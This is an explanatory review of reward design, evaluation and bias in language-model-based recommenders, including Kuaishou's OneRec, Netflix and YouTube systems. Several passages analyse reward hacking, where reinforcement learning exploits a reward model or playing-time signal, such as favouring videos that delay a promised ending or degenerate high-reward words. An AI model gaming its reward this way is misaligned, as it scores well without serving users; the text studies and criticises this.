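*OneRec* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of the recommender that learned from whole sessions of 5 to 10 videos. The criteria for a high-quality session included watching at least five of the videos, watching for longer than a set time, and liking, saving or sharing something. A reward model then scored the recommender's own suggestions, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became DPO pairs. Watch time rose by 1.6%.

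The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents V1, which uses reinforcement learning instead, so that training isn't limited to what the old recommender showed. V1 generates 512 videos for each user in a random 1% sample, scores them and trains on the scores with ECPO, the stabilised form of GRPO.

The main reward is the P-Score, short for preference score. One network predicts several reactions to a video, such as a click, a long view or a like, and a final layer merges what it has learned into a single number $p$. Let $y_k$ be 1 if the user reacted in way $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that reaction. The final layer's loss is

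$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k w_k \big[ y_k \log p + (1-y_k) \log(1-p) \big].$$

The team presents the P-Score as a personalised replacement for hand-tuned weights. But if $q_k$ is the true probability of reaction $k$ for a given user and video, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

$$p = \frac{\sum_k w_k q_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A perfectly trained P-Score is thus a weighted average of the reaction probabilities. The probabilities differ by user, but the team sets the same weights for everyone.

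Suppose one video has a 60% chance of a long view from Ines and a 4% chance of a like, and another has a 40% chance of a long view and a 20% chance of a like. If the score is a weighted average in which long views count twice as much as likes, the first video scores higher, 0.41 to 0.33. If likes count twice as much as long views, the second scores higher, 0.27 to 0.23, even though nothing about Ines has changed. The team doesn't publish its weights.

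Two further rewards serve the platform. Reinforcement learning had cut the share of generated codes that matched a real video to below 50%, so the team added a reward for valid output, which raised the share to 95%. The other reward promotes business aims, including the health of the creator community, commercial needs and exposure for new videos.

The team's example of a business aim is limiting videos from content farms, which are accounts that mostly repost and clip existing videos. Without a separate filter, OneRec showed noticeably more of these videos than the old system had. The team therefore set a target share $f$ for them. Whenever their share exceeded $f$, the team multiplied the P-Score of each farm video by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Exposure to farm videos fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

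Kuaishou changed what people saw by editing the reward, even though their tastes hadn't changed. Many viewers may have been better off, but the team justified the change by its effect on the platform's "ecosystem" and did not report asking viewers. An operator could use the same multiplier to promote videos that sell more advertising. The change also shows that the team doesn't fully trust its preference score, since it had to override the score to limit these videos.

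### Longer viewing and the first A/B tests

Before settling on the P-Score, the OneRec team tested a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a user would view a video. With 128 candidates per request, reinforcement learning on this reward increased OneRec's lead over the old system in app time from 1.11% to 1.49%. But the shortfall in videos viewed, also relative to the old system, grew from 12.8% to 15.1%. People spent more time on fewer videos, and the team acknowledged that longer viewing does not necessarily mean better recommendations. With the P-Score as the reward, reinforcement learning raised app time by 0.26% on the main app and video views by 0.17%.

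The simpler reward also led to what the team calls "slight reward hacking". Training on candidates from the current model, instead of an older copy, raised the predicted viewing probability by 5.6%, but the gain in app time rose only from 1.51% to 1.56%. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between offline reward scores and live engagement.

In the main A/B test of V1, the new system served 5% of traffic on both Kuaishou and its Lite app for a week. One group received the model's recommendations directly. For another, the service used the reward model again to select from the generated candidates. The table shows the change from the existing system.

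| Measure | Kuaishou, model alone | Kuaishou, with selection | Lite, model alone | Lite, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

The model alone matched the old system on time spent and did worse on likes and comments. Almost all the improvement came from selection by the reward model, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the new architecture.

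These percentages are small. For someone who uses the app for an hour a day, 0.54% is about 19 seconds. But the groups are very large, and the team treats a 0.1% change in app time as statistically significant. A later Kuaishou experiment supports roughly that threshold. *PROMISE* (2026) reports a gain of 0.121% (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.20%) from a week-long test with about 20 million users in each group.

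More than half of OneRec's headline gain in app time came from fresher recommendations, as the V1 report's appendix shows. At busy times, Kuaishou saves computing power by answering some requests with recommendations stored from earlier ones. OneRec replaced only these stored recommendations, so the headline test compared its fresh recommendations with stale ones from the old system. The team also ran a 1% group in which the old system computed fresh recommendations for every request. Compared with that group, OneRec increased app time by only 0.20% on the main app and 0.55% on Lite, where likes were 1.7% lower.

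### Rewarding playing time directly

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) replaces the predicted reactions with real ones. It bases the reward on playing time because this is the most plentiful signal and correlates closely with time in the app. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so V2 compares each video's playing time with those of similarly long videos the same user has watched. It groups videos by the logarithm of their length. With base 2, for instance, one group would cover 32 to just under 64 seconds.

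If $P$ is the list of the user's past playing times in the relevant group, a new video with playing time $t$ gets the score

$$q = \frac{\text{number of times in } P \text{ that are at most } t}{\text{number of times in } P}.$$

Suppose Ines has played eight videos in one group for 5, 8, 12, 15, 20, 33, 41 and 58 seconds, and she plays a new one for 41 seconds. Seven of the eight past times are 41 seconds or less, so $q = 7/8 = 0.875$.

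V2 then turns the score into one of three training values:

$$A = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } q \text{ is in the top quarter of the training batch and the user did not press dislike,} \\ -1 & \text{if the user pressed dislike or gave similar negative feedback,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the scores in the batch are spread evenly, the cut-off is about 0.75 and Ines's video gets +1. In a batch with many high scores, the same video could get 0. V2 uses these values directly as advantages in GBPO, which limits the size of the updates.

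Comparing watch time with a user's own history stops heavy viewers and very long videos from dominating the reward. Some bias towards length remains within each group, since Ines can watch a 60-second video for 41 seconds but can't do the same with a 35-second one unless it repeats. The reward also has no absolute standard, so the videos she watches longest can still earn +1 even if she regrets the whole evening of viewing. Unless she presses dislike, a video she abandons after one second gets 0, the same as one she watches for a typical time.

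The team compared several versions of this training with V1 in A/B tests. The results below are for the main app.

| Training of V2 | Time in the app | Video views | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing time, old system's recommendations only | +0.165% | −0.9% | −0.2% | −5.0% |
| Playing time, OneRec's recommendations included | +0.227% | +0.7% | +2.9% | +6.4% |
| The same setting in a second comparison | +0.299% | +0.6% | +2.4% | +0.9% |
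| Reward model | +0.269% | +0.5% | +6.6% | +15.5% |
| Playing time and reward model | +0.283% | +0.6% | +7.0% | +8.8% |

In the first row, V2 learned only from reactions to videos that the old system had recommended. People spent more time in the app but wrote fewer comments and viewed fewer videos. Adding reactions to OneRec's own recommendations reversed both declines. The team attributes this to self-improvement, in which the model learns from the consequences of its own choices. V1's reward model may also have already selected many of those videos for their likelihood of drawing likes and comments, so that V2 inherited some of that preference, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

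The second and third rows also give reason for caution. The team describes them as the same setting, but comments rose by 6.4% in one and 0.9% in the other. The team does not explain this difference, which is larger than many of the effects companies report for comments.

Rewarding playing time beat using the reward model by only 0.03 percentage points on time in the app, far less than the margin of error in the *PROMISE* test. On the Lite app, the difference was 0.05 points. Comments differed much more, at 0.9% against 15.5% on the main app and 4.0% against 11.3% on Lite. Two rewards with nearly the same result on the company's main measure can therefore produce quite different behaviour. More comments aren't necessarily better for users, since people also comment when they are angry.

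To keep the system simple, the team used only the playing-time reward in the final test. V2 increased app time over V1 by 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Lite. Seven-day retention, which the team calls LT7, rose by 0.069% on Kuaishou and 0.034% on Lite.

When the team sent all requests in a separate 1% group to V2, every engagement measure it reported for the main app improved, with comments rising by 29%. But views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and by 36.7% on Lite, which the team describes as a critical challenge. New creators would lose much of their audience under this system.

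### Does user feedback prevent reward hacking?

The V2 team writes that rewards based on user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking", which is partly right. A reward model can wrongly predict that Ines will watch a video to the end, and reinforcement learning can then find more videos that exploit the same error. V2 avoids this problem because it measures how long she actually watched.

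But playing time can also differ from what Ines values. Suppose a video promises a surprise at the end, and she watches for 41 seconds before finding that there isn't one. The system recorded her playing time correctly, and the video may still earn +1. A model trained on many such cases will learn to recommend videos that delay their ending. This is also reward hacking, if the term means scoring well without achieving what the reward was supposed to stand for, and measuring playing time more accurately won't remove it.

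V2's reward is in one way easier to exploit than V1's, because it uses only playing time and explicit negative feedback. V1's P-Score combines several reactions, so a video that people watch but rarely like loses some of its advantage. The team found that combining the two kinds of reward balanced time and interactions better, but it left the reward model out of the final version.

The team also claims to have linked short-term watching to "long-term satisfaction". Its long-term evidence is LT7, which measures whether people keep using the app. Someone may return because they enjoy it, out of habit, or because their friends send them videos there. Neither OneRec report includes a survey that could distinguish these reasons. The team acknowledges as a limitation that V2 uses a fixed rule to connect immediate reactions with long-term value instead of optimising long-term value directly.

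### What other services count as success

Companies often choose a training signal because it is plentiful. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a system for Kuaishou's live streams that uses a reward model trained on clicks to adjust the probabilities of item codes as it generates them. The researchers preferred clicks to follows and gifts because clicks were "denser and more stable", which made the reward easier to estimate. The V2 team gave a similar reason for using playing time. Choosing signals this way is statistically sound, but it favours reactions that take little thought. Every video a viewer is shown produces a playing time, whereas a follow or a paid gift requires a decision.

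Some newer systems combine several signals. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) adds separate generators for watch time, shares and new videos to the OneRec recommender at Kwai Brazil, a short-video service, and gives each generator a quota of candidates. For Kuaishou's push notifications, *HGenPush* (2026) adds signals about what people watch after they click. Compared with training on clicks alone, this raised the share of videos played to the end by 0.90% and the rate of forwarding by 7.57%. A click may only mean that the notification's title attracted attention, so including what people watch afterwards improves the signal, though it still depends on behaviour.

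Operators of shopping services count sales, as Zou and colleagues did at JD. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) tested its system, HERO, on the home page of the Chinese marketplace 1688 and measured gross merchandise value, the total value of goods sold. The table gives the main success measures from these and related tests.

| Service | Source | Measure and reported change |
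|---|---|---|
| Kwai Brazil, short videos | *Multi-Decoder OneRec* | Usage time per device +0.37%, users returning after seven days +0.19% |
| Kuaishou, notifications | *HGenPush*, first version | Daily active users +0.126%, click rate +0.998%, app time +0.095% |
| Kuaishou, local services | *OneRec Technical Report* | Sales value +21.0%, number of buyers +18.6% |
| 1688, shopping | *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* | Sales value +3.4% over an existing generative recommender |

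The 1688 result has a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 6.1%, so the true gain could be small. HERO's gain over a traditional recommender was much larger, at 25.3%, which shows how strongly a reported gain depends on the baseline.

A purchase is probably better evidence of what someone wants than long viewing time, because it costs money and usually takes some thought. But sales value also rises when people buy a more expensive version of the same product or something they later regret. For Kuaishou's local services, the *OneReason Technical Report* measures success by revenue and impressions, and the researchers estimate the benefit to Kuaishou at hundreds of millions of yuan a year. These figures don't show how much customers benefited.

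YouTube's PLUM is also in production. He et al. attribute its performance to both the pretrained language model and the extra training on watch histories. PLUM's handcrafted reward for clicked videos plays the same role as Kuaishou's scores.

### A fine-tuned judge at Netflix

A/B tests are slow, and a bad version can annoy real users. Companies therefore want models that predict the result in advance. In *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model to evaluate rows of titles on the Netflix home page. The model predicts whether a user will play something from a row, given the titles in the row, the user's viewing history, the time and the device.

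The researchers first gave a highly capable, untuned model the same evidence twice, asking it once to justify a "play" and once to justify a "skip". In 960 of 1,246 cases, both arguments passed a check for invented or distorted facts. For one user, who skipped a row of romantic and comic films, the model cited a recent run of light-hearted titles as a reason to play the row and a longer history of intense dramas as a reason to skip it.

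Ziabari and colleagues call this "bidirectional rationalization". The experiment shows that a plausible, factually correct explanation is poor evidence that a prediction is right. It didn't test whether the model's own verdicts would be arbitrary, because the researchers told the model which outcome to defend.

The judge was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Without tuning, it predicted "play" three times as often as "skip" on balanced data. When asked for evidence before its answer, it predicted "play" 24 times as often. For training, a larger model wrote a rationale for each outcome. SFT taught the judge to reproduce the rationale that matched what the user did, and DPO then used that rationale as the chosen answer and the opposite one as the rejected answer.

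The tuned judge scored 32.2% higher than the untuned one on macro-F1, which weights plays and skips equally. It matched Netflix's existing evaluation model, which relies on many handcrafted features. Training on the labels alone, without rationales, raised the score by 30.6%, so most of the benefit came from learning which rows people played.

That result also weakens the claim that the judge's explanations reveal what drove each prediction. During training, a rationale counted as correct if its conclusion matched the user's action, whether or not it gave the user's actual reason. Ines might play *Gattaca* because a friend mentioned it, but a rationale that attributed this to her taste for science fiction would still count as correct.

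When a user plays a title, the researchers label every row above it as skipped, assuming that the user saw those rows and wasn't interested. A user who scrolls quickly to a familiar row may not have looked at the others. Playing a title also doesn't show that the user enjoyed it. If Netflix chose recommenders with this judge, it would be selecting for predicted plays, even if the judge's written reasons sounded like an assessment of quality.

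### Simulated users

Other researchers simulate a whole visit to a service. In *AlignUSER*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B to act as a user who can search, click, rate, buy or leave. The model first learns to predict the page that follows each action. Then, at each step of a recorded human session, it proposes three other actions, observes where they lead, and explains in writing why the human's action was better. It trains on the human's action together with this explanation.

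On recorded shopping sessions, AlignUSER predicted the exact next action 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for GPT-4.1 without AlignUSER's training. Its sessions averaged 5.1 pages, close to the human average of 5.3. Its purchase rate differed from that of real shoppers by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 9.9 for the best earlier simulator.

The researchers also compared simulated results with 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform. AlignUSER+, a version with extra memory and reasoning steps, came closest of the simulators to reproducing how the competing systems ranked by the average number of pages real users visited. Someone may visit many pages because the suggestions are appealing or because they can't find a meal they want, so even a simulator that predicted this measure perfectly wouldn't show which system served people better.

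The training method makes the stronger assumption that the human's choice was better than the alternatives. It always asks the model to explain why, including why the choice led to better future outcomes. If a shopper bought something on impulse and returned it the next day, AlignUSER would still learn a justification for the purchase. This makes sense for imitating behaviour, but it prevents the model from learning to recognise a mistake.

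Bougie and colleagues asked their synthetic users how satisfied they were, on a scale from 1 to 10. On MovieLens, the average was 2.60 for random recommendations, 3.28 for the most popular films and 3.88 for LightGCN, a conventional neural recommender. The order is plausible, but the researchers compared it only with general trends in earlier work and did not check the scores against the satisfaction of the people whose histories the synthetic users had received.

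## Popularity bias, repetition and feedback loops

Accuracy and engagement figures are averages over all users, so they can look good even when everyone gets the same few items. On data from the Steam game store, Gao and colleagues trained SASRec on only 4,096 examples, and it ranked the same game first for all 1,000 users. Its HR@5 was 0.066, not far below the 0.078 of BIGRec, a language model trained with SFT to write titles. On a dataset of CDs, SASRec ranked one of two albums first for every user and still scored higher than BIGRec (0.023 to 0.013).

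Writers on "filter bubbles" often conflate two problems. One is concentration across users, where different people get the same items. The other is narrowing for a single user, where one person's recommendations become more alike or stay close to what that person already chose. Concentration can occur without narrowing, as when a service shows everyone the same ten films from ten genres. A service that shows Ines only science fiction and her brother only westerns narrows each person's recommendations without giving them the same items.

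### Where concentration comes from

Some concentration is in the log before training starts, and SFT teaches the model to reproduce the log's proportions.

Picking a single answer exaggerates differences in popularity. Suppose that 6 of 100 people with Ines's history watched *Gattaca* next and that no other film drew more than 5. A perfectly trained SFT model gives *Gattaca* a probability of 0.06. If the software always outputs the most probable title, all 100 people get *Gattaca*.

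Titles made of common tokens also have an advantage. *Decoding Matters* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a further distortion in beam search, the step-by-step search for the most probable titles. Multiplying token probabilities penalises long titles, so developers often divide the logarithm of the product by the title's length. But many tokens in a long title are nearly certain once the first few are in place. These "ghost tokens" hardly lower the probability yet still count towards the length, so the division inflates the scores of titles that contain them.

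For example, suppose a two-token title has a probability of 0.06 and a six-token title 0.03. Their log probabilities are −2.8 and −3.5. Dividing each by its title's token count gives −1.4 and −0.6, so the longer title ranks higher although it is half as likely.

According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, untuned language models show weaker popularity bias than conventional recommenders, and several studies find that fine-tuning increases this bias. Results vary by dataset, however. In the RosePO experiments, the SFT model favoured less popular books.

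### What DPO aims for

The preference loss can add concentration of its own. Gao and colleagues prove this for DPO with an exact formula. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the share of people with history $x$ who chose item $y$, and let $q(y \mid x)$ be the rate at which the developer draws $y$ as a negative. The model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}.$$

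The proof is short. Take any two films $a$ and $b$ and leave out $x$ to save space. Training pairs have $a$ chosen and $b$ rejected at the rate $p(a)q(b)$, and the reverse at the rate $p(b)q(a)$. The loss on these pairs is lowest when the model's predicted chance that $a$ wins equals the fraction of pairs in which it does:

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(a) - \hat r(b)\big) = \frac{p(a)q(b)}{p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)}.$$

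Solving for the difference gives

$$\hat r(a) - \hat r(b) = \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)} - \log \frac{p(b)}{q(b)}.$$

Setting $\hat r(y) = \log (p(y)/q(y)) + c$, for any constant $c$, satisfies this for every pair of films at once, so it minimises the whole loss. Substituting the implicit reward $\hat r(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ and solving for $\pi$ gives the theorem.

Now suppose two films have popularities of 0.04 and 0.01, the reference model copies those proportions, and the developer draws negatives uniformly. The reference model favours the first film by 4 to 1. At the DPO optimum the ratio becomes $4 \times 4^{1/\beta}$:

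| $\beta$ | Ratio at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 64 to 1 |
| 0.1 | about 4.2 million to 1 |

If the developer instead draws negatives in proportion to popularity, $q$ equals $p$ and the fraction is 1 for every film. The optimum is then the reference model, which still favours the first film by 4 to 1. RosePO draws popular items more often as negatives, which shifts the optimum in this direction.

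Under the theorem, a user's top recommendation can stay the same. The same film comes first at both 4 to 1 and 16 to 1, so a service that shows only the most probable title would look the same. The difference matters when the software samples titles according to their probabilities, or when the reference model ranks titles differently from the log. Suppose the SFT model gives the less popular film a probability of 0.3 and the more popular one 0.2, because the first fits Ines's history better. With $\beta = 1$ and uniform negatives, DPO multiplies these by 0.01 and 0.04, which gives 0.003 and 0.008, so the more popular film moves ahead.

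In practice, training also stops well short of the optimum. Developers typically make only a few passes over the data, and most histories in a log occur only once. The model is therefore trained on a single choice for each such history and has to estimate the rest of the distribution from similar users.

### What DPO and self-play did in practice

Gao and colleagues first tested the theorem in a cold-start setting, where the model recommends without any history. They drew 100 items each from MovieLens and Goodreads, sorted them into five groups by popularity and trained on 4,096 examples with random negatives. After SFT, recommendations were slightly skewed towards the most popular group. After DPO, nearly all of them came from that group. This setup is close to the theorem's ideal case, because every example has the same empty history and each item is the chosen one about 40 times on average.

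Their main test used real user histories and a one-billion-parameter language model. The table shows the share of users whose top recommendation was one of the three most recommended items.

| Method | MovieLens | Goodreads | CDs | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (BIGRec) | 25.6% | 31.7% | 26.0% | 39.1% |
| S-DPO | 24.5% | 32.7% | 21.2% | 35.1% |
| D3 | 32.4% | 25.8% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| SPRec with random negatives | 22.2% | 33.8% | 25.4% | 25.3% |
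| SPRec | 15.1% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 25.6% |

S-DPO hardly changed the concentration on MovieLens and Goodreads, where the difference was about ten users each, and reduced it on the other two datasets. The large effect in the cold-start test therefore did not carry over to recommendation with histories. The more serious problem is the concentration already present after SFT, when three items accounted for a quarter to two-fifths of all top recommendations. Gao and colleagues don't report the same figure for users' actual next choices, which would show how much of this concentration reflects taste.

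SPRec, their proposed remedy, uses the model's own recommendations as negatives, an approach the researchers call self-play. In each of five rounds, the current model recommends an item for every training history. The model is then trained with SFT on the users' choices, followed by DPO with the user's choice as the chosen item and the model's recommendation as the rejected one. If the model recommends *Gattaca* to 30% of users, *Gattaca* becomes the rejected item in about 30% of pairs.

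The theorem helps explain what self-play can achieve. Drawing negatives from the current model makes $q$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and with $\beta = 1$ the two cancel, leaving $\pi^* = p$. A model whose ratio had drifted to 16 to 1 would return to the log's ratio of 4 to 1. Self-play can therefore remove concentration that training added, but it still trains the model to match the popularity in the log. A smaller $\beta$ can make the update overshoot. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal update takes the ratio from 16 to 1 down to 1 to 1, and the next takes it back to 16 to 1.

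SPRec's recommendations were less concentrated than those of the other main methods on all four datasets. On MovieLens, 28% of its top recommendations were distinct titles, compared with 18% for S-DPO. SPRec was less accurate than S-DPO on Goodreads, with an HR@5 of 0.033 compared with 0.042, though this was still slightly above SFT's 0.031. It was more accurate than S-DPO on MovieLens and Steam. Each of these accuracy differences between SPRec and S-DPO comes from eight or nine users out of about a thousand, so they could all be due to chance.

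On Steam, the same training with random negatives reduced concentration as much as it did with self-play negatives, which are the model's own outputs. On the other three datasets, self-play negatives worked clearly better.

### Repetition within one user's list

One person's list can be repetitive even if different users get different items. Bao and colleagues compared top-ten lists from BIGRec and SASRec for musical instruments, books and CDs. The titles in BIGRec's lists were more alike, the categories were less varied, and the lists more closely resembled the user's history.

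One proposed explanation for the narrowing is that beam search can fill the list with continuations of a single high-scoring opening, such as "PlayStation 3" and "PlayStation 4". Another is that language models tend to copy from their prompts, and here the prompt lists what the user already chose. These comparisons are direct evidence of narrowing within a single list, but not over months of use.

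Their remedy, debiasing-diversifying decoding (D3), needs no further training of the language model. It drops the division by length, which removes the advantage of ghost tokens. It also mixes in a second score at each step, from a recommender that doesn't read text:

$$\tilde S = \alpha\, S_{\text{LM}} + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{TF}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's running score for a partial title and $S_{\text{TF}}$ is the score from SASRec, the text-free model. Suppose the software has written "The", and SASRec gives all films starting with "The" a combined probability of 0.20, including 0.05 for films that continue with "Matrix". SASRec's contribution for "Matrix" is then $\log(0.05/0.20) = \log 0.25$, which the wording of the title does not affect.

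On Amazon video games, D3 raised BIGRec's HR@10 from 0.061 to 0.077. Dropping the length division alone raised it to 0.073, so this simpler change accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. Adding SASRec's scores increased the variety of categories. Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, also increased variety but reduced HR@10 on five of six datasets.

D3 can make one user's list more varied while making different users' lists more alike. In the SPRec comparison above, it raised the share of recommendations going to the three most recommended items from 25.6% to 32.4% on MovieLens and from 39.1% to 45.6% on Steam. The likely reason is SASRec, which had too little training data in that comparison and favoured the same few items for everyone. Bao and colleagues trained SASRec on much more data, but they measured variety within lists, which wouldn't show whether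 different users' lists had become more alike.

### When recommendations become training data

A service usually retrains its recommender on what people did with earlier recommendations, so a small bias could grow with each round. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated this process on film ratings, Amazon books and Yelp reviews. They trained each system on the earlier part of each dataset and divided the later part into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each user as that user had actually chosen. They then added these recommendations to the data as if the user had chosen them, and retrained the system.

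Only one of the three systems, A-LLMRec, was an LLM-based recommender. In the other two, GPT-4o wrote user profiles or invented interactions for a conventional recommender to learn from. Both recommended items that were more popular than the ones people had chosen, on all three datasets. A-LLMRec's recommendations were no more popular than people's choices, or were slightly less popular, perhaps because it sometimes made up titles. Between 4% and 13% of its recommendations matched no real item. Overall, the bias towards popular items grew over the five periods.

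Park and colleagues call this a stress test because the simulated users accept every recommendation. A real person can skip one, and that reaction corrects the data. When the researchers replaced half of the added items with real choices, the biases remained but were generally weaker. A-LLMRec's recall on films then rose by 24% over the periods, whereas it had fallen by up to 6% with recommendations alone.

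Park and colleagues also report that A-LLMRec split users into two increasingly separate groups. The distance between the groups' average vectors grew from 3.7 to 9.3, while LightGCN, a conventional recommender, showed a much weaker trend or none. But the researchers grouped users by their positions in the last period and traced the groups backwards, which makes it more likely that the gap will be largest at the end. The two groups also had nearly identical genre preferences and received items of similar popularity, so it is hard to call this polarisation in the usual sense.

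The proposed explanation is that the model comes to rely on its own past recommendations. For 86 to 92% of users, the model gave the most attention to a history item that the simulation had added. When half the choices were real, the figure fell to between 45 and 65%. A fall of roughly that size would be expected if the model gave equal attention to real and added items and the history contained fewer added ones. The experiment shows that a closed loop can sustain and increase a bias, but it isn't evidence that a real person's feed narrows over time.

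### Different recommendations for different groups

A recommender can also treat people with the same history differently because of their actual or inferred demographic traits. The survey by Wang and colleagues covers studies of gender, age, ethnicity and religion, and gives the example of a model that suggests romances to women and action or science fiction to men. Some models infer gender from a name or viewing history, so removing the explicit label may not remove the difference.

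Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, tested how one sentence about a user's identity affects recommendations. They gave three untuned models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B, a user's film or music history, then the same history with a true statement of the user's gender, age or both. Because any rewording can change a language model's answers, they also tested three paraphrases that contained no personal information. The identity statements changed the recommendation lists more than the paraphrases did.

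The lists also shifted, on average, towards the stated group's favourites for all three models on both datasets. To measure this, Gan and Dong subtracted each item's popularity among all users from its popularity within the group, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A film that scores 0.6 among women and 0.4 overall has an excess of 0.2. If the films on Ines's list have an average excess of 0.02 without the statement and 0.07 with it, her list has shifted 0.05 towards the group's favourites.

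Shifting towards a group's favourites did not clearly make recommendations more accurate. Gan and Dong tested a correction that re-ranked the lists to lower items popular in the stated group, most strongly for users whose own history was unusual for that group. This cut the average shift by 62%, while HR@20 rose and NDCG@20 fell slightly.

A model's errors in guessing users' attributes add to the problem. In *EchoTrace*, GPT-4o inferred profiles for 5,400 MovieLens users from their histories and got gender wrong for 25%. It labelled about 86% of the users as men. Roughly 72% of people in the full dataset are men, so calling everyone a man would have been nearly as accurate. It also got age wrong for 74% and occupation for 93%, the latter partly because it used labels such as "film critic" that aren't in the dataset. It labelled only 12% of Amazon book buyers as men, though the data don't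 include their actual gender.

These results concern untuned models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning on user behaviour strengthens or weakens the stereotypes. It could weaken them, because a log gives the model better evidence about the individual, or strengthen them, because the log also records how tastes differ between groups.

### Using language models to widen recommendations

A language model's general knowledge can also help a recommender suggest subjects that a person has never looked at. Conventional recommenders struggle to do this because they learn from connections between interests already in the log. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a YouTube system that uses Google's Gemini models to do it.

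YouTube groups its short videos into clusters by topic. A lightly tuned language model takes two clusters that a user has watched and proposes a new one, and a conventional recommender then picks videos from the new cluster. Running the language model for billions of users would cost too much, so YouTube computes the proposals in advance for pairs of clusters and looks them up when a user arrives.

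The system was meant to provide novelty, but after fine-tuning on fewer than 8,000 examples, about 40% of the model's proposals repeated its training examples. Adding more examples did not improve novelty in A/B tests. Reinforcement learning against a reward model failed. After 5,000 steps, the share of answers in the correct format fell from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept proposing high-reward words such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys".

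Wang and colleagues therefore separated the two tasks. One model proposes five times as many clusters as the service needs, sampling at a high temperature to vary them. A second model, trained on how users reacted to earlier proposals, selects the best. This keeps user feedback from changing the model that proposes clusters.

In live experiments, the selection step slightly reduced the share of recommendations from clusters new to the user, but that share remained the highest of any recommender compared on the platform. People also engaged with a wider range of clusters than they did without the selection step. These results are evidence that a language model can counter the narrowing of an individual user's recommendations, at least during the experiments. An earlier paper on the system, *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2024), leaves long-term effects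 to future work.

The YouTube researchers also report higher "user satisfaction", but they measured it by positive playback and how often people finished videos, and did not ask users. Active users' range of interests grew more than other users', perhaps because active users supplied more of the feedback.

The experiment doesn't settle whether different users' recommendations became more alike. Users with the same two clusters get the same precomputed proposals, and the selection model favours whatever earlier users responded to best. If Ines and thousands of others who watch science fiction and cookery all get gardening next, they all gain the same new interest.

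## Effects on general abilities, refusals and privacy

When YouTube's reinforcement learning failed, the damage was obvious because almost none of the model's answers were in the right format. Recommender training can also damage abilities that recommendation tests don't measure, such as answering a science question or refusing to help with a crime. Researchers have measured the loss of general knowledge directly in recommenders. The evidence on refusals below comes from models trained on harmless data other than recommendation data, so applying it to recommenders is an inference.

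### General abilities

Neural networks often lose old abilities while learning a new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve both tasks, but the training loss covers only the new one. A change that makes *Twelve Monkeys* more probable for Ines lowers the loss even if it also makes the model worse at arithmetic.

*Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting in language models fine-tuned to produce the semantic IDs of products for the e-commerce company Shopify. It tested two of the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school and professional subjects with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

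| Model | Before training | After, no general text | After, with 10% general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 64.6% | 24.9% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.4% | 25.3% | 39.4% |

When trained without general text, both models did no better than guessing on multiple-choice exam questions. Mixing in web pages, code and mathematics recovered less than a fifth of the smaller model's loss and about a quarter of the larger model's. A model that scores at chance may still have the knowledge and have lost only the ability to answer with a letter. Both models could still interpret shopping queries written in ordinary language.

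The general text slightly lowered the smaller model's recall in the top 50, from 0.210 to 0.203, and made little difference to the larger model's recommendations. Kangaspunta and colleagues therefore used it only with larger models. They deployed the smaller model because it was faster, so Shopify's live recommender was not trained on general text.

The models in Kuaishou's *OpenOneRec Technical Report* start from Qwen3 and have to follow instructions and explain recommendations as well as pick items. To keep more of Qwen3's general abilities, the team mixed general text into both pre-training and SFT, favouring material that requires reasoning. Pre-training still made the models worse at following instructions and reasoning. SFT restored basic abilities but did not fully restore general reasoning.

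To close that gap, the team used on-policy distillation. The tuned model answers a general question, and the original Qwen3 scores every token of the answer. The reward for token $x_t$, which the team limits to a fixed range, is

$$R_t = \log \pi_{\text{original}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the original gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.8. If the original gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.3. Training therefore makes the tuned model answer more like the original. Item codes complicate this because the original model has no such tokens. The team warns that discarding answers with item codes could make the codes more and more probable until training collapses, so the team penalises those answers and cuts them short.

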